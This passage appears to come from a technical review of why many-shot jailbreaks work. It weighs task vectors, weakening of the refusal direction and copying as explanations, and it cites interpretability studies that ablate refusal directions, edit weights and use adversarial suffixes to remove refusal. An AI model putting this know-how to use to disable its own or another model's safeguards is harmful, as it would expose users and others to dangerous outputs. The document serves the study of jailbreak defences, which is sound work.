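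They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 100 prompts that each contained ten pairs of opposites and then a new word. For every attention head *a*, they averaged its output at the last token, which gives ā for that task. Next they shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might stand next to "slow" and the pairs no longer followed a rule. On a shuffled prompt *p̃*, the model is less likely to produce *y*, the correct opposite of the final word. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the unshuffled prompts and measured how far the probability of *y* rose:

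$$\text{CIE}(a\mid\tilde p) = P(y\mid\tilde p,\; a:=\bar a) - P(y\mid\tilde p)$$

This is the head's causal indirect effect. Todd and colleagues averaged it over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks:

$$\text{AIE}(a) = \frac{1}{18\times 25}\sum_{t=1}^{18}\sum_{i=1}^{25}\text{CIE}(a\mid\tilde p_{t,i})$$

The index *t* runs over the tasks, and *i* runs over the shuffled prompts for each task. A head with a high average indirect effect can restore much of the missing rule by itself. GPT-J has 448 heads, and the team kept the ten with the highest scores. Most were in the early-middle layers, and they attended mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. The antonym function vector is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. The team added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, at the last token of a prompt without demonstrations.

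Across six tasks, adding function vectors raised accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 (70B). These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences, including some that called for a different answer. When a word was followed by "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced its opposite 52.7% of the time with the vector and 2.4% without it.

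Todd and colleagues found that function vectors have almost no effect when added in the last layers, so they must work by triggering computation in the layers after the insertion point. They can't simply shift one word's representation onto another's. An antonym vector that did so would have to turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", so adding it twice would change nothing, which is possible only if the vector is zero. A vector that produced compliance could also work by triggering later computation, so it wouldn't need to point away from the refusal direction.

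*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) traces part of how such a vector forms in Gemma-1 2B. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation into a few components that people can often interpret. Some of these components, called task-detection features, respond when a completed example shows a task, such as a word followed by its opposite. Others, called task-execution features, activate just before the model has to do the task. About 90% of the execution features' activity fell on the arrow tokens. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features, so the execution features depend on them.

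### The hypothesis for refusal

In a chat prompt, the assistant-start tokens occupy the place of the last arrow. The hypothesis is that harmful demonstrations make attention heads write a vector for "answer the request" at these tokens, while the request itself produces a signal to refuse there. If the two effects simply add on a logarithmic scale, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})} = b + t_n - r(x)$$

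where *r*(*x*) is the push towards refusal from request *x*, *t*ₙ is the push towards answering after *n* demonstrations, and *b* covers everything else. Suppose that a model without demonstrations complies once in 1,000 attempts. Its log-odds are then −6.9, so the task vector must contribute 6.9 before the model complies half the time. In this picture *t*ₙ would be the physical form of the evidence that accumulates in the Bayesian posterior.

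"Displaces" could also mean that the task vector stops the refusal signal from forming, so that *r*(*x*) itself shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Measuring the signal while the model complies would distinguish the two processes, since it should still be strong if the task vector outweighs refusal but weak if the task vector prevents it.

The hypothesis makes several predictions:

- The vector alone should make the model comply with a harmful request when the prompt contains no demonstrations.
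- With harmful demonstrations in the prompt, ablating the heads that write the vector should restore refusal.
- Inserting a vector taken from demonstrations of refusal should make the model refuse, even with harmful demonstrations still in the prompt.
- Vectors taken from longer runs of harmful demonstrations should be more effective.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a standard for the first prediction. A task vector counts as successfully formed if it performs better than no demonstrations and about as well as the demonstrations themselves. For deceptive requests, Anil and colleagues' 205-demonstration prompts produced harmful replies from Claude 2.0 about 73% of the time. A vector that replaced those demonstrations would have to raise compliance from almost zero to close to that rate. An increase to 5% would show that the vector had an effect but would leave most of the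 attack unexplained.

The experiment also needs more controls than its harmless versions. Overwriting the activation at an assistant-start token would erase any refusal signal stored there, so the model might comply even if the inserted vector contained no task. Adding a function vector to the activation avoids this problem. If the dummy request is harmless, the saved activation may also encode that harmlessness, which could lead the model to treat the current request as harmless. Using a harmful dummy request avoids this. A third control would be a vector from benign demonstrations, which also show an assistant answering requests. If that vector worked equally well, the effect would not depend on the demonstrations' harmful content.

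### Limits of a single vector

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an inserted task vector behaves like a single demonstration that blends the original ones. They derived this from simplified transformers with linear attention. In these models, a single demonstration can only support a rule *y* = *Wx* where the matrix *W* has rank one, so every output is a multiple of one fixed vector.

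That rules out most two-way tasks, such as switching letters between lower case and capitals. For a pair *x* and *y*, the same *W* would have to satisfy both *y* = *Wx* and *x* = *Wy*. Both outputs lie along the same line, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying *W* twice then gives *x* = *c*²*x*, so *c* is 1 or −1. That leaves only copying, where *y* = *x*, and negation, where *y* = −*x*. Antonyms should behave roughly like negation.

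Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The table shows accuracy on tasks that run in both directions at once.

| Two-way task | Full demonstrations | Task vector alone |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between lower and upper case | 100% | 55% |
| Translate between English and Italian | 70% | 47% |
| Switch between singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| Give the antonym | 83% | 73% |
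| Copy the letter | 100% | 98% |

The vectors did well on the two exceptions and poorly on the rest. They were far more accurate when each direction was a separate task, with scores of 91% in one direction and 99% in the other for the change of case.

This limit may not matter much for refusal, because "Answer every request" is a uniform rule and harmful demonstrations don't require the model to treat two kinds of input in opposite ways. The claim that a vector has about the same effect as one demonstration is a bigger problem. In Dong and colleagues' tests of Llama-13B, inserting a vector into a prompt without demonstrations gave about the same accuracy as one to three real demonstrations, depending on the type of task. But even eight harmful demonstrations had almost no effect on Claude 2.0. If a vector were equivalent to as few demonstrations for refusal, a single vector at its normal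 strength would produce very little compliance, and the effect of a hundred demonstrations would have to come from many vectors at different positions or from some other mechanism. However, nobody has measured this equivalence for refusal, and a blend of a hundred demonstrations may be much cleaner evidence than any one of them.

Inserting several vectors helps somewhat. On two-way tasks with four real demonstrations in the prompt, Llama-13B scored 67.2%. Adding one vector at the last arrow raised the score to 70.4%, and adding vectors at all five arrows raised it to 72.5%.

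Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, extracted activations from different tokens in question-and-answer prompts for three Gemma 3 models. On most tasks, only the colon just before the answer yielded a vector that worked in a new prompt. But once the prompt had shown a complete example, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly all the formatting tokens. A probe that detects "this is a run of answered harmful requests" at tokens throughout a prompt would therefore not locate the vector that causes compliance.

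Their results also bear on the prediction about longer prompts. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors taken after more examples worked better, roughly in line with the models' own improvement. The other two tasks involved counting colours or fruit in a list. The models learned them from 32 examples, but the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks need intermediate steps that don't fit into one local vector.

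Even a successful task vector may not last through a long reply. When a task required several different operations in a row, the vector before the answer usually supported only the first, and a harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens. But a vector that controlled only the first few tokens might be enough, because refusal depends heavily on how the reply begins. The attack that pre-writes the assistant's opening words shows this dependence. Once the vector had produced a compliant opening, that opening could keep the model complying for the rest of the reply.

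A model can also represent several tasks at once. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed addition examples that gave the sum as a numeral or as a word in English, French or Spanish, with 20 examples of each form. Asked for 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B gave one of the four forms a probability of about 52% and each of the others between 11% and 22%. In Llama-3 8B, task vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the separate tasks, at positions that reflected the proportions of the examples. When Xiong and colleagues blended two task vectors and inserted the result, the model again divided its probability between the tasks. But it also gave more irrelevant answers than it did with mixed examples, so blending accounts for only part of their effect.

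This means the tasks of complying and refusing could both be active at the assistant-start tokens, before the model picks a word, and the demonstrations could change the balance between them. Xiong and colleagues note that a model tends to settle on one task after the first token, so a small shift in that balance could change the whole reply.

### The closest causal evidence

No published experiment seems to have extracted a task vector from harmful demonstrations and inserted it into a harmful request without the demonstrations. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) came closest in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. For each of many kinds of jailbreak, they averaged the change it made to the activation at the end of a request. Subtracting one kind's average change usually restored refusal against the other kinds too, but this doesn't show whether the subtracted change represented a task.

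In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing competition between a task and refusal, although they studied question format and used no harmful demonstrations. They took 3,668 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and made an open-ended version without the answer options. They gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and both models refused some of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Llama chose the correct letter about as often for questions it usually refused in open-ended form as for questions it never refused, so the refusals did not reflect missing knowledge.

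The team then estimated what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of a refusal stayed near zero throughout. On open questions that the model tended to refuse, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11.

They also measured how closely the activations aligned with a refusal direction, which they computed from prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. On this scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. For dangerous questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, alignment at layer 11 was about 0.11–0.12 in the open version and 0.035–0.038 in the multiple-choice version. The multiple-choice scores were close to those of harmless questions, which were about 0.03. Even the open-version scores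 were far below the 0.34 measured for a set of clearly harmful prompts.

To test causation, Epifantsev and colleagues ranked Llama's attention heads by how much each directly raised the scores of the four answer letters. They then ablated the top ten on multiple-choice questions that the model mostly refused when asked as open questions. They measured refusal as the probability that the first token was "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals to open questions and 1.7% of its other replies. Ablation lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating ten randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little.

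This is causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is small. After the ablation, the model was still about 13 times as likely to give the correct letter as to begin a refusal. Part of the effect may also arise because next-token probabilities must sum to 1, so removing heads that favour the letters makes other tokens more probable even if those heads never acted on refusal. That would fit the version of the hypothesis in which a task outweighs refusal, but it would not show that the task prevents refusal from forming.

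The order of the layers supports the same conclusion. The ablated heads were in layers 24 to 31, but alignment with the refusal direction was already weak at layer 11. Later layers can't affect earlier ones at the same token, so these heads can't have caused the weak alignment, and something earlier in the network must have.

The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker. Its alignment with the refusal direction differed between formats in the same way, but all the values were close to zero and the samples of refused questions were small (40 and 27). Ablating the letter heads did not restore refusal in Qwen3-8B, or in Llama when the system prompt told the model to reply only with a letter.

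That instruction was the main cause of the effect. The test used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form and answered correctly in multiple-choice form. When the prompt listed the options and said that the question was multiple-choice, the probability of a refusal was 0.34–0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system message or the user's message. A clear demand for one kind of output can therefore suppress refusal without any examples. It is unknown whether harmful demonstrations suppress refusal through the same parts of the network.

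One reason to doubt this view is that the letter heads act directly on the output in the last quarter of the network, where function vectors have almost no effect. The heads that Todd and colleagues identified act much earlier. To test whether harmful demonstrations write an "answer the request" vector, researchers would need to find the heads that respond to those demonstrations and ablate the ones in the early and middle layers, before the model determines how its reply will begin.

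## The view that examples shift the refusal direction

On the refusal-direction account, the demonstrations weaken the push towards refusal, *r*(*x*), until the model answers, whereas a task vector would be something they add to the model's activations.

Researchers have already found a direction that controls refusal in many chat models, which gives this account a stronger starting point in one respect. It is still an open question whether harmful demonstrations act on that direction.

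### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the assistant-start tokens. For each of these tokens *i* and each layer ℓ, they averaged the activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_{i,\ell}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_{i,\ell}(t)$$

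This is the difference in means. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts and leaves what separates the two groups. A model with 32 layers and five assistant-start tokens gives 160 such vectors. The team tested them all on a separate set of prompts and kept the one that best removed refusal when ablated and best produced it when added, while changing other behaviour the least.

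To ablate the direction, they subtracted each activation's component along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

Here r̂ is the vector *r* scaled to length 1, and r̂ᵀ*x* is the component of *x* along it. If r̂ were (1, 0) and the activation were (3, 4), the component would be 3 and ablation would leave (0, 4). The team ablated the direction at every layer and every token so that no later layer could add it back. For the addition test, they added *r* to the activation (*x*′ = *x* + *r*) at every token, but only in the layer that *r* came from.

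They ran both tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablation sharply reduced these refusals and led to unsafe answers. Addition made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga and called yoga potentially harmful. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reported that ablating one such direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and that the direction stayed much the same across tasks.

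Arditi and colleagues also edited the models' weights so that no component could write to the direction, which is equivalent to ablating it in every run. On 159 HarmBench requests, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers 78–84% of the time. The edited Llama 2 models did so 61–80% of the time without a system prompt, but only 4–23% of the time with their default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. They found that the prompt's wording did not fully explain the difference between the two families. Still, text in the prompt greatly reduced harmful answers from the edited Llama 2 models, even though these models could no longer use the direction. Harmful demonstrations are also text in the prompt, so they might change refusal without acting through the direction.

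Text other than examples can reduce alignment with the refusal direction. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to humans, that an attacker optimises to stop a model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with an adversarial suffix and with a random suffix of the same length. Alignment with the refusal direction at the last token was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. The adversarial suffix lowered it almost to the level of harmless requests.

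The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction normally attended to the request, but adding the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix. A long run of demonstrations could plausibly do the same. The experiment covered one suffix and one small model, but its design is worth copying because the random suffixes served as controls, showing that not just any extra text has this effect.

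### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector until ablating it produced answers to harmful requests, adding it produced refusals of harmless ones, and ablating it left harmless answers unchanged. Then they searched for several perpendicular vectors *b*₁ to *b*ₖ whose mixtures would all pass the same tests:

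$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0$$

These mixtures form a cone. The team found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although directions drawn from the larger cones were less reliable.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one, the other often became weaker in later layers, because those layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. So they also required that ablating either direction leave the alignment of the model's activations with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this requirement, and in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together removed refusal more effectively than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, likewise suppressed refusal more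 by removing several closely related directions than by removing one.

Part of the disagreement comes from computing the refusal direction from different prompts. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the alignment between these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, where 1 means identical. Ablating any one of them usually reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed test, but ablating a single direction computed from a blend of all 11 kinds reversed 70–87%, depending on the model.

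When Joad and colleagues added any one of the directions, refusal rates rose for both harmful and harmless requests, in most cases to over 90%. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited the law or its own lack of a body.

In some larger models, removing one direction barely reduces refusals. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations, then extracted the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer with one or more directions removed.

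| Model | Unedited | One direction (difference in means) | One direction (Winninger) | Three (Winninger) | Five (Winninger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions from the 8B and 14B models had no effect on refusal, so damage to the network doesn't explain the increases. Size may not fully explain why refusal was harder to remove from some models. Removing one direction eliminated most refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, which is nearly as large as Qwen3 8B, and Arditi and colleagues' weight edit worked on a 72B model. Unlike Qwen2.5 7B, the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their training also differs. According to *Refusal geometry reflects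 refusal training* (2026), training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make single-direction ablation less effective.

It's also unclear whether Winninger's extra directions are refusal directions in the full sense. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first one made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second made it refuse some of them, but the output soon became nonsense. The third and fourth had no clear effect.

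Harmful demonstrations could leave the difference-in-means component intact and weaken refusal along another direction, so measuring along a single direction could miss their effect. Text can weaken refusal this way, at least in principle. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised adversarial suffixes to suppress one of their independent directions, and these suffixes succeeded as jailbreaks 36% of the time.

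### Activations drift as demonstrations accumulate

The most direct evidence about demonstrations comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful request and recorded the activation at the final token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

An activation with thousands of dimensions is hard to plot, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They fitted it to activations from harmful and benign requests without any demonstrations and kept the top two directions. In the resulting two-dimensional plot, harmful requests fell in one region and benign ones in another. They then plotted the activations from the many-shot prompts on the same axes.

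With one demonstration, the activations for the harmful request fell in the harmful region. With 16, they formed a separate cluster on the benign side. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations lay between these two, ordered by number of demonstrations. Both models showed the same progression. Chen and colleagues interpret it as many small shifts adding up, one from each demonstration.

Some evidence suggests that the map captures the refusal direction. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a blog post that preceded their paper, Arditi and colleagues reported that the first principal component alone separated harmful from harmless instructions. After a certain layer, this component coincided with the difference in means.

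However, Chen and colleagues do not report which layer they used. This matters because the same prompt can have a positive component along the refusal direction in one layer and a negative one in another. In Qwen3-14B, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that harmful instructions extended along this direction mainly in layers 25 to 39, while harmless instructions had positive components in the middle layers and negative ones in the final layers.

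### Demonstrations as gradient steps

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing the demonstrations to training data. When developers fine-tune a model on harmful question-answer pairs, each pair produces a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would make its answer more probable. Training moves the weights a small step in that direction. According to the implicit fine-tuning theory, putting the same pairs in a prompt has nearly the same effect on the activations without changing the weights.

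The theory starts from an exact piece of algebra, set out in *Learning without training* (2025). Let *a*(*x*) be the output of an attention layer at the last token when the prompt holds only the request *x*, and *a*(*C*, *x*) the output when demonstrations *C* come first. Call the difference Δ. The next step in the layer is an MLP, whose first operation multiplies this output by a weight matrix *W*. Then

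$$W\,a(C,x) = \left(W + \frac{(W\Delta)\,a(x)^{\top}}{\lVert a(x)\rVert^{2}}\right) a(x)$$

Multiplying out the right side gives *Wa*(*x*) + *W*Δ, which equals the left side. So the layer gives the same output as it would with no demonstrations and slightly different weights. The change to *W* is a rank-one matrix, which is a column multiplied by a row. A full transformer layer also needs a small correction outside this matrix. As the model processes the prompt token by token, the weight changes accumulate much like steps of gradient descent.

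The identity holds for any context, so a cake recipe placed before the request would also produce a rank-one change in the effective weights. The algebra alone therefore can't show that harmful demonstrations change the weights in the direction that training on harmful answers would. The change also depends on the request, since *a*(*x*) appears in the formula, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every later request. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic transformers but leaves analyzing models trained on language to future work.

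Chen and colleagues then add the claim about harmful training. They treat the *N* demonstrations as one small gradient step on the harmful answers and approximate the resulting shift in the activation *Z*(*x*) of the target request:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

The loss 𝓛ᵢ is high when the model assigns a low probability to the *i*th harmful answer, so changing the weights θ by a step against its gradient makes that answer more probable. The factor ∇Z(*x*) converts this change in the weights into a change in the activation. The step size is η, and the approximation holds only if the step is small.

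As written, the formula doesn't explain why more demonstrations have a larger effect. Suppose each demonstration contributes the same shift *d* after multiplication by η. Sixteen of them sum to 16*d*, but dividing by *N* brings the total back to *d*, the shift from a single demonstration. The paper's formula for ordinary fine-tuning adds up the gradients without dividing by *N*, so its total does grow with more examples. To explain the larger effect, the derivation would have to include a sum like this or a step size that increases with *N*, but it includes neither.

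Another repair would be to average over the whole prompt, including the text outside the demonstrations. If that text counts for as much as *k* demonstrations, the shift from *N* demonstrations is proportional to *N*/(*N* + *k*). With *k* = 4, the shift reaches 20% of its maximum after one demonstration, 50% after four and 80% after 16. This resembles the dilution in Anil and colleagues' averaging head. The order of Chen and colleagues' clusters is consistent with either a shift that levels off in this way or a sum that grows steadily.

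Research on harmless tasks gives another reason for doubt. In the averaged formula, the order of the examples makes no difference. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) found that in-context learning was significantly more sensitive to the order of the examples than two standard training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

A better test would be to fine-tune the model slightly on the same demonstrations and measure how far and in which direction the request's activation moves. If the theory is right, putting the demonstrations in the prompt should move the activation the same way, and harmless demonstrations should move it the way fine-tuning on harmless answers does. Chen and colleagues derive this match from their approximation but do not measure it. For now, implicit fine-tuning is a useful analogy for the drift but not an established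 cause of it.

### Other explanations for the drift

The plotted drift shows that the activation's position on the map correlates with the number of demonstrations, but other things also change with that number, including prompt length. A prompt with 16 demonstrations is many times as long as a prompt with one, and Chen and colleagues report no comparison with harmless demonstrations of equal length. They fitted the map to short, isolated requests, so any long conversation might have an unusual position on it.

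Every question in the demonstrations also opened the same way, and every answer had the same layout, so adding more demonstrations could have made the model more likely to answer in that form. Harmless demonstrations with the same layout would show how much of the drift came from length and format rather than harmful content.

Related evidence suggests that the control could change the interpretation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocuous questions and approaches its harmful goal over several turns. As the earlier turns accumulated, the activations for the final, harmful reply also moved towards the benign cluster. The conversation history contained no explicitly harmful exchanges, so this drift can occur without harmful demonstrations. Arbitrary harmless text might not have the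 same effect, though, because an attacker had designed each turn to lead to the next.

It is also unclear what the axis measures. Chen and colleagues built their map from harmful requests, which the models normally refuse, and benign ones, which they normally answer. An axis that separates these groups may track refusal or whether the model represents the request as harmful. Demonstrations could therefore move the activation by making that representation less harmful, or by weakening refusal while leaving it unchanged. Arditi and colleagues say their own direction could likewise represent "harm" or "danger". *HARC* (2026) found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions at some layers but share one axis at others, so the missing layer number also matters for interpreting Chen and colleagues' axis.

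The activations' position on the map also doesn't match the attack's success very well. With 16 demonstrations, the activations lay entirely on the benign side in both models. If that position determined the reply, Qwen2.5-7B should have answered nearly every request with 16 or more demonstrations. But most attacks on it failed at 32 demonstrations, where Chen and colleagues give the success rate as 22% in one place and 39.5% in another. Some of those failures may have been harmless or confused answers instead of refusals. Chen and colleagues report no success rates for 1 to 16 demonstrations, the range in which they measured the drift, so readers can't check whether the model began to comply as its activations crossed to the benign side.

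### A comparison with steering

If demonstrations work by removing the refusal direction, they should make a model's activations more like those produced when an experimenter removes that direction. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) compared the two sets of activations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The researchers first steered the model against its refusal direction and collected its answers to harmful requests. They then used 1 to 64 of these request-answer pairs as demonstrations for the unsteered model. Both runs contained the same final request and answer, so the researchers could compare the activations token by token.

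The two sets of activations were closest with no demonstrations and grew further apart as demonstrations were added, even though the model stopped refusing many requests with 32 to 64 of them. Mishra and colleagues concluded that demonstrations and steering bypass refusal in different ways.

The measurement counts against the claim that demonstrations and steering change activations in the same way, but it doesn't rule out that both reduce the refusal component, because it includes differences in all dimensions. Suppose a request normally has a refusal component of 5, and steering reduces it to 0. The normal and steered activations are then 5 units apart. Now suppose 64 demonstrations also reduce the component to 0, but shift the activation by 12 units in unrelated dimensions because the prompt is longer and covers other topics. The distance from the steered activation rises to 12, even though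 the refusal components match. Measuring the component along the refusal direction in the same runs would have been more informative.

Mishra and colleagues also proved, under practical assumptions, that prompts almost never reproduce a steered activation exactly, so a prompt may not be able to achieve everything that steering can. The refusal-direction account can still hold without an exact match, because it only requires the activation's component along the refusal direction to fall far enough to prevent refusal.

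### Restoring the lost component

The test that would confirm this view is to put back what the demonstrations removed. Let *s*₀ be the component along the refusal direction at an assistant-start token when the model reads a harmful request alone, and *s*ₙ the component after *n* harmful demonstrations. During the many-shot run, the experimenter changes the activation *h* to

$$h' = h + (s_0 - s_n)\,\hat r$$

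This returns the component to its original value and leaves the demonstrations' other effects unchanged. If the model refuses again, the loss of that component was necessary for its compliance. If it still complies, the demonstrations must be acting in some other way, or along refusal directions that the test did not restore. For models such as Qwen3 8B, the experimenter would have to restore the components along several directions at once.

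Adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse even questions about yoga, so a large correction would restore refusal whatever the demonstrations had done. The experimenter should add back only the amount lost, and check that the same amount doesn't make the model refuse harmless requests that follow the same demonstrations. Adding a vector of equal size in a random direction would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

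The reverse experiment lowers the component by *s*₀ − *s*ₙ in a prompt without demonstrations. On this view, the model should then comply about as often as it does with the demonstrations. If compliance rose only slightly, the refusal direction would account for a small part of the attack.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports the closest result so far, in dialogues that question a proposition and later reaffirm it. Reaffirmation restored the model's explicit endorsement of the proposition, but its refusal-related state recovered only partially. In 13 selected cases, an intervention restored refusal in most of the reaffirmed dialogues but in none of those that stopped at the questioning, where the refusal signal was weaker. Adding a further shift along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11 of the 13, while an equal shift in a random direction restored it in only one.

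So shifting activations along this direction can restore refusal that a conversation has weakened, at least in a small, selected sample. Nobody seems to have published the same test with many harmful demonstrations. Chen and colleagues restored refusal by appending one demonstration of a refusal, but the added text could have worked by changing the task the model inferred just as easily as by shifting activations along the refusal direction.

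## The view that copying or a changed persona overrides refusal

After a run of harmful demonstrations, a model might answer a harmful request by copying what the assistant did in the earlier turns, or by predicting the reply of a different character who doesn't refuse. Either could happen without the model inferring a task or losing its refusal signal. Copying requires a much simpler mechanism, which researchers already understand fairly well.

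### How attention heads copy text

When a text contains the tokens A B C and, much later, A B again, many models predict C next, even if the tokens are random. Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of attention heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the residual stream at the next position, so the stream at C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to C and makes C more probable as the next token. Researchers call the second head an induction head. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction heads emerge abruptly during training, just as in-context learning sharply improves.

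*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that ablating induction heads removed almost all in-context learning from small attention-only models. The paper treats its evidence for models with MLPs as only suggestive, because in-context learning in those models could also come from attention and MLP layers working together.

An induction head would have the most to copy at the first word of a reply. Every assistant turn starts with the same tokens, and the head searches for earlier copies of the last one. In a prompt with a hundred demonstrations, it will find a hundred copies, each followed by the first word of a compliant answer.

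The rest of the answer is harder to explain by copying, since the answer to a new request appears nowhere in the prompt. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) did find heads in Llama 2 7B that copy whole words made of several tokens, such as "windowpane". These heads attend to the end of the word they are about to copy, while ordinary induction heads attend to the next token. Other heads might copy something as general as "a numbered list of instructions", but that is much more abstract than a single word.

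### Copying wrong answers

The best causal evidence for harmful copying comes from experiments with wrong labels. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt. They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts whose labels were consistently wrong, where every positive review, for example, was labeled "negative".

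GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with 40 wrong examples than with 40 correct ones. The model was imitating the examples, not just making random errors. On datasets with more than two labels, it chose the specific wrong label taught by the examples about twice as often as it did without them.

Halawi and colleagues then read off what each model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect examples. The two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and from there the incorrect examples made the predictions steadily worse. On all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model. Llama 2 7B showed a similar split between layers 13 and 17, and instruction-tuned models also showed a split.

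The team zeroed out either the attention heads or the MLPs in the late layers to see which components lowered accuracy. The table gives accuracy, in percent, when the examples were wrong.

| Model | Unmodified | Late attention heads off | Late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

The late heads clearly matter in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, turning them off didn't help at all.

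Next, they looked for individual heads that copy false labels. They scored each head *h* by how much attention it pays, when the model reaches a new input *x*, to the labels *y*ᵢ of earlier examples from the same class:

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x,y_i)$$

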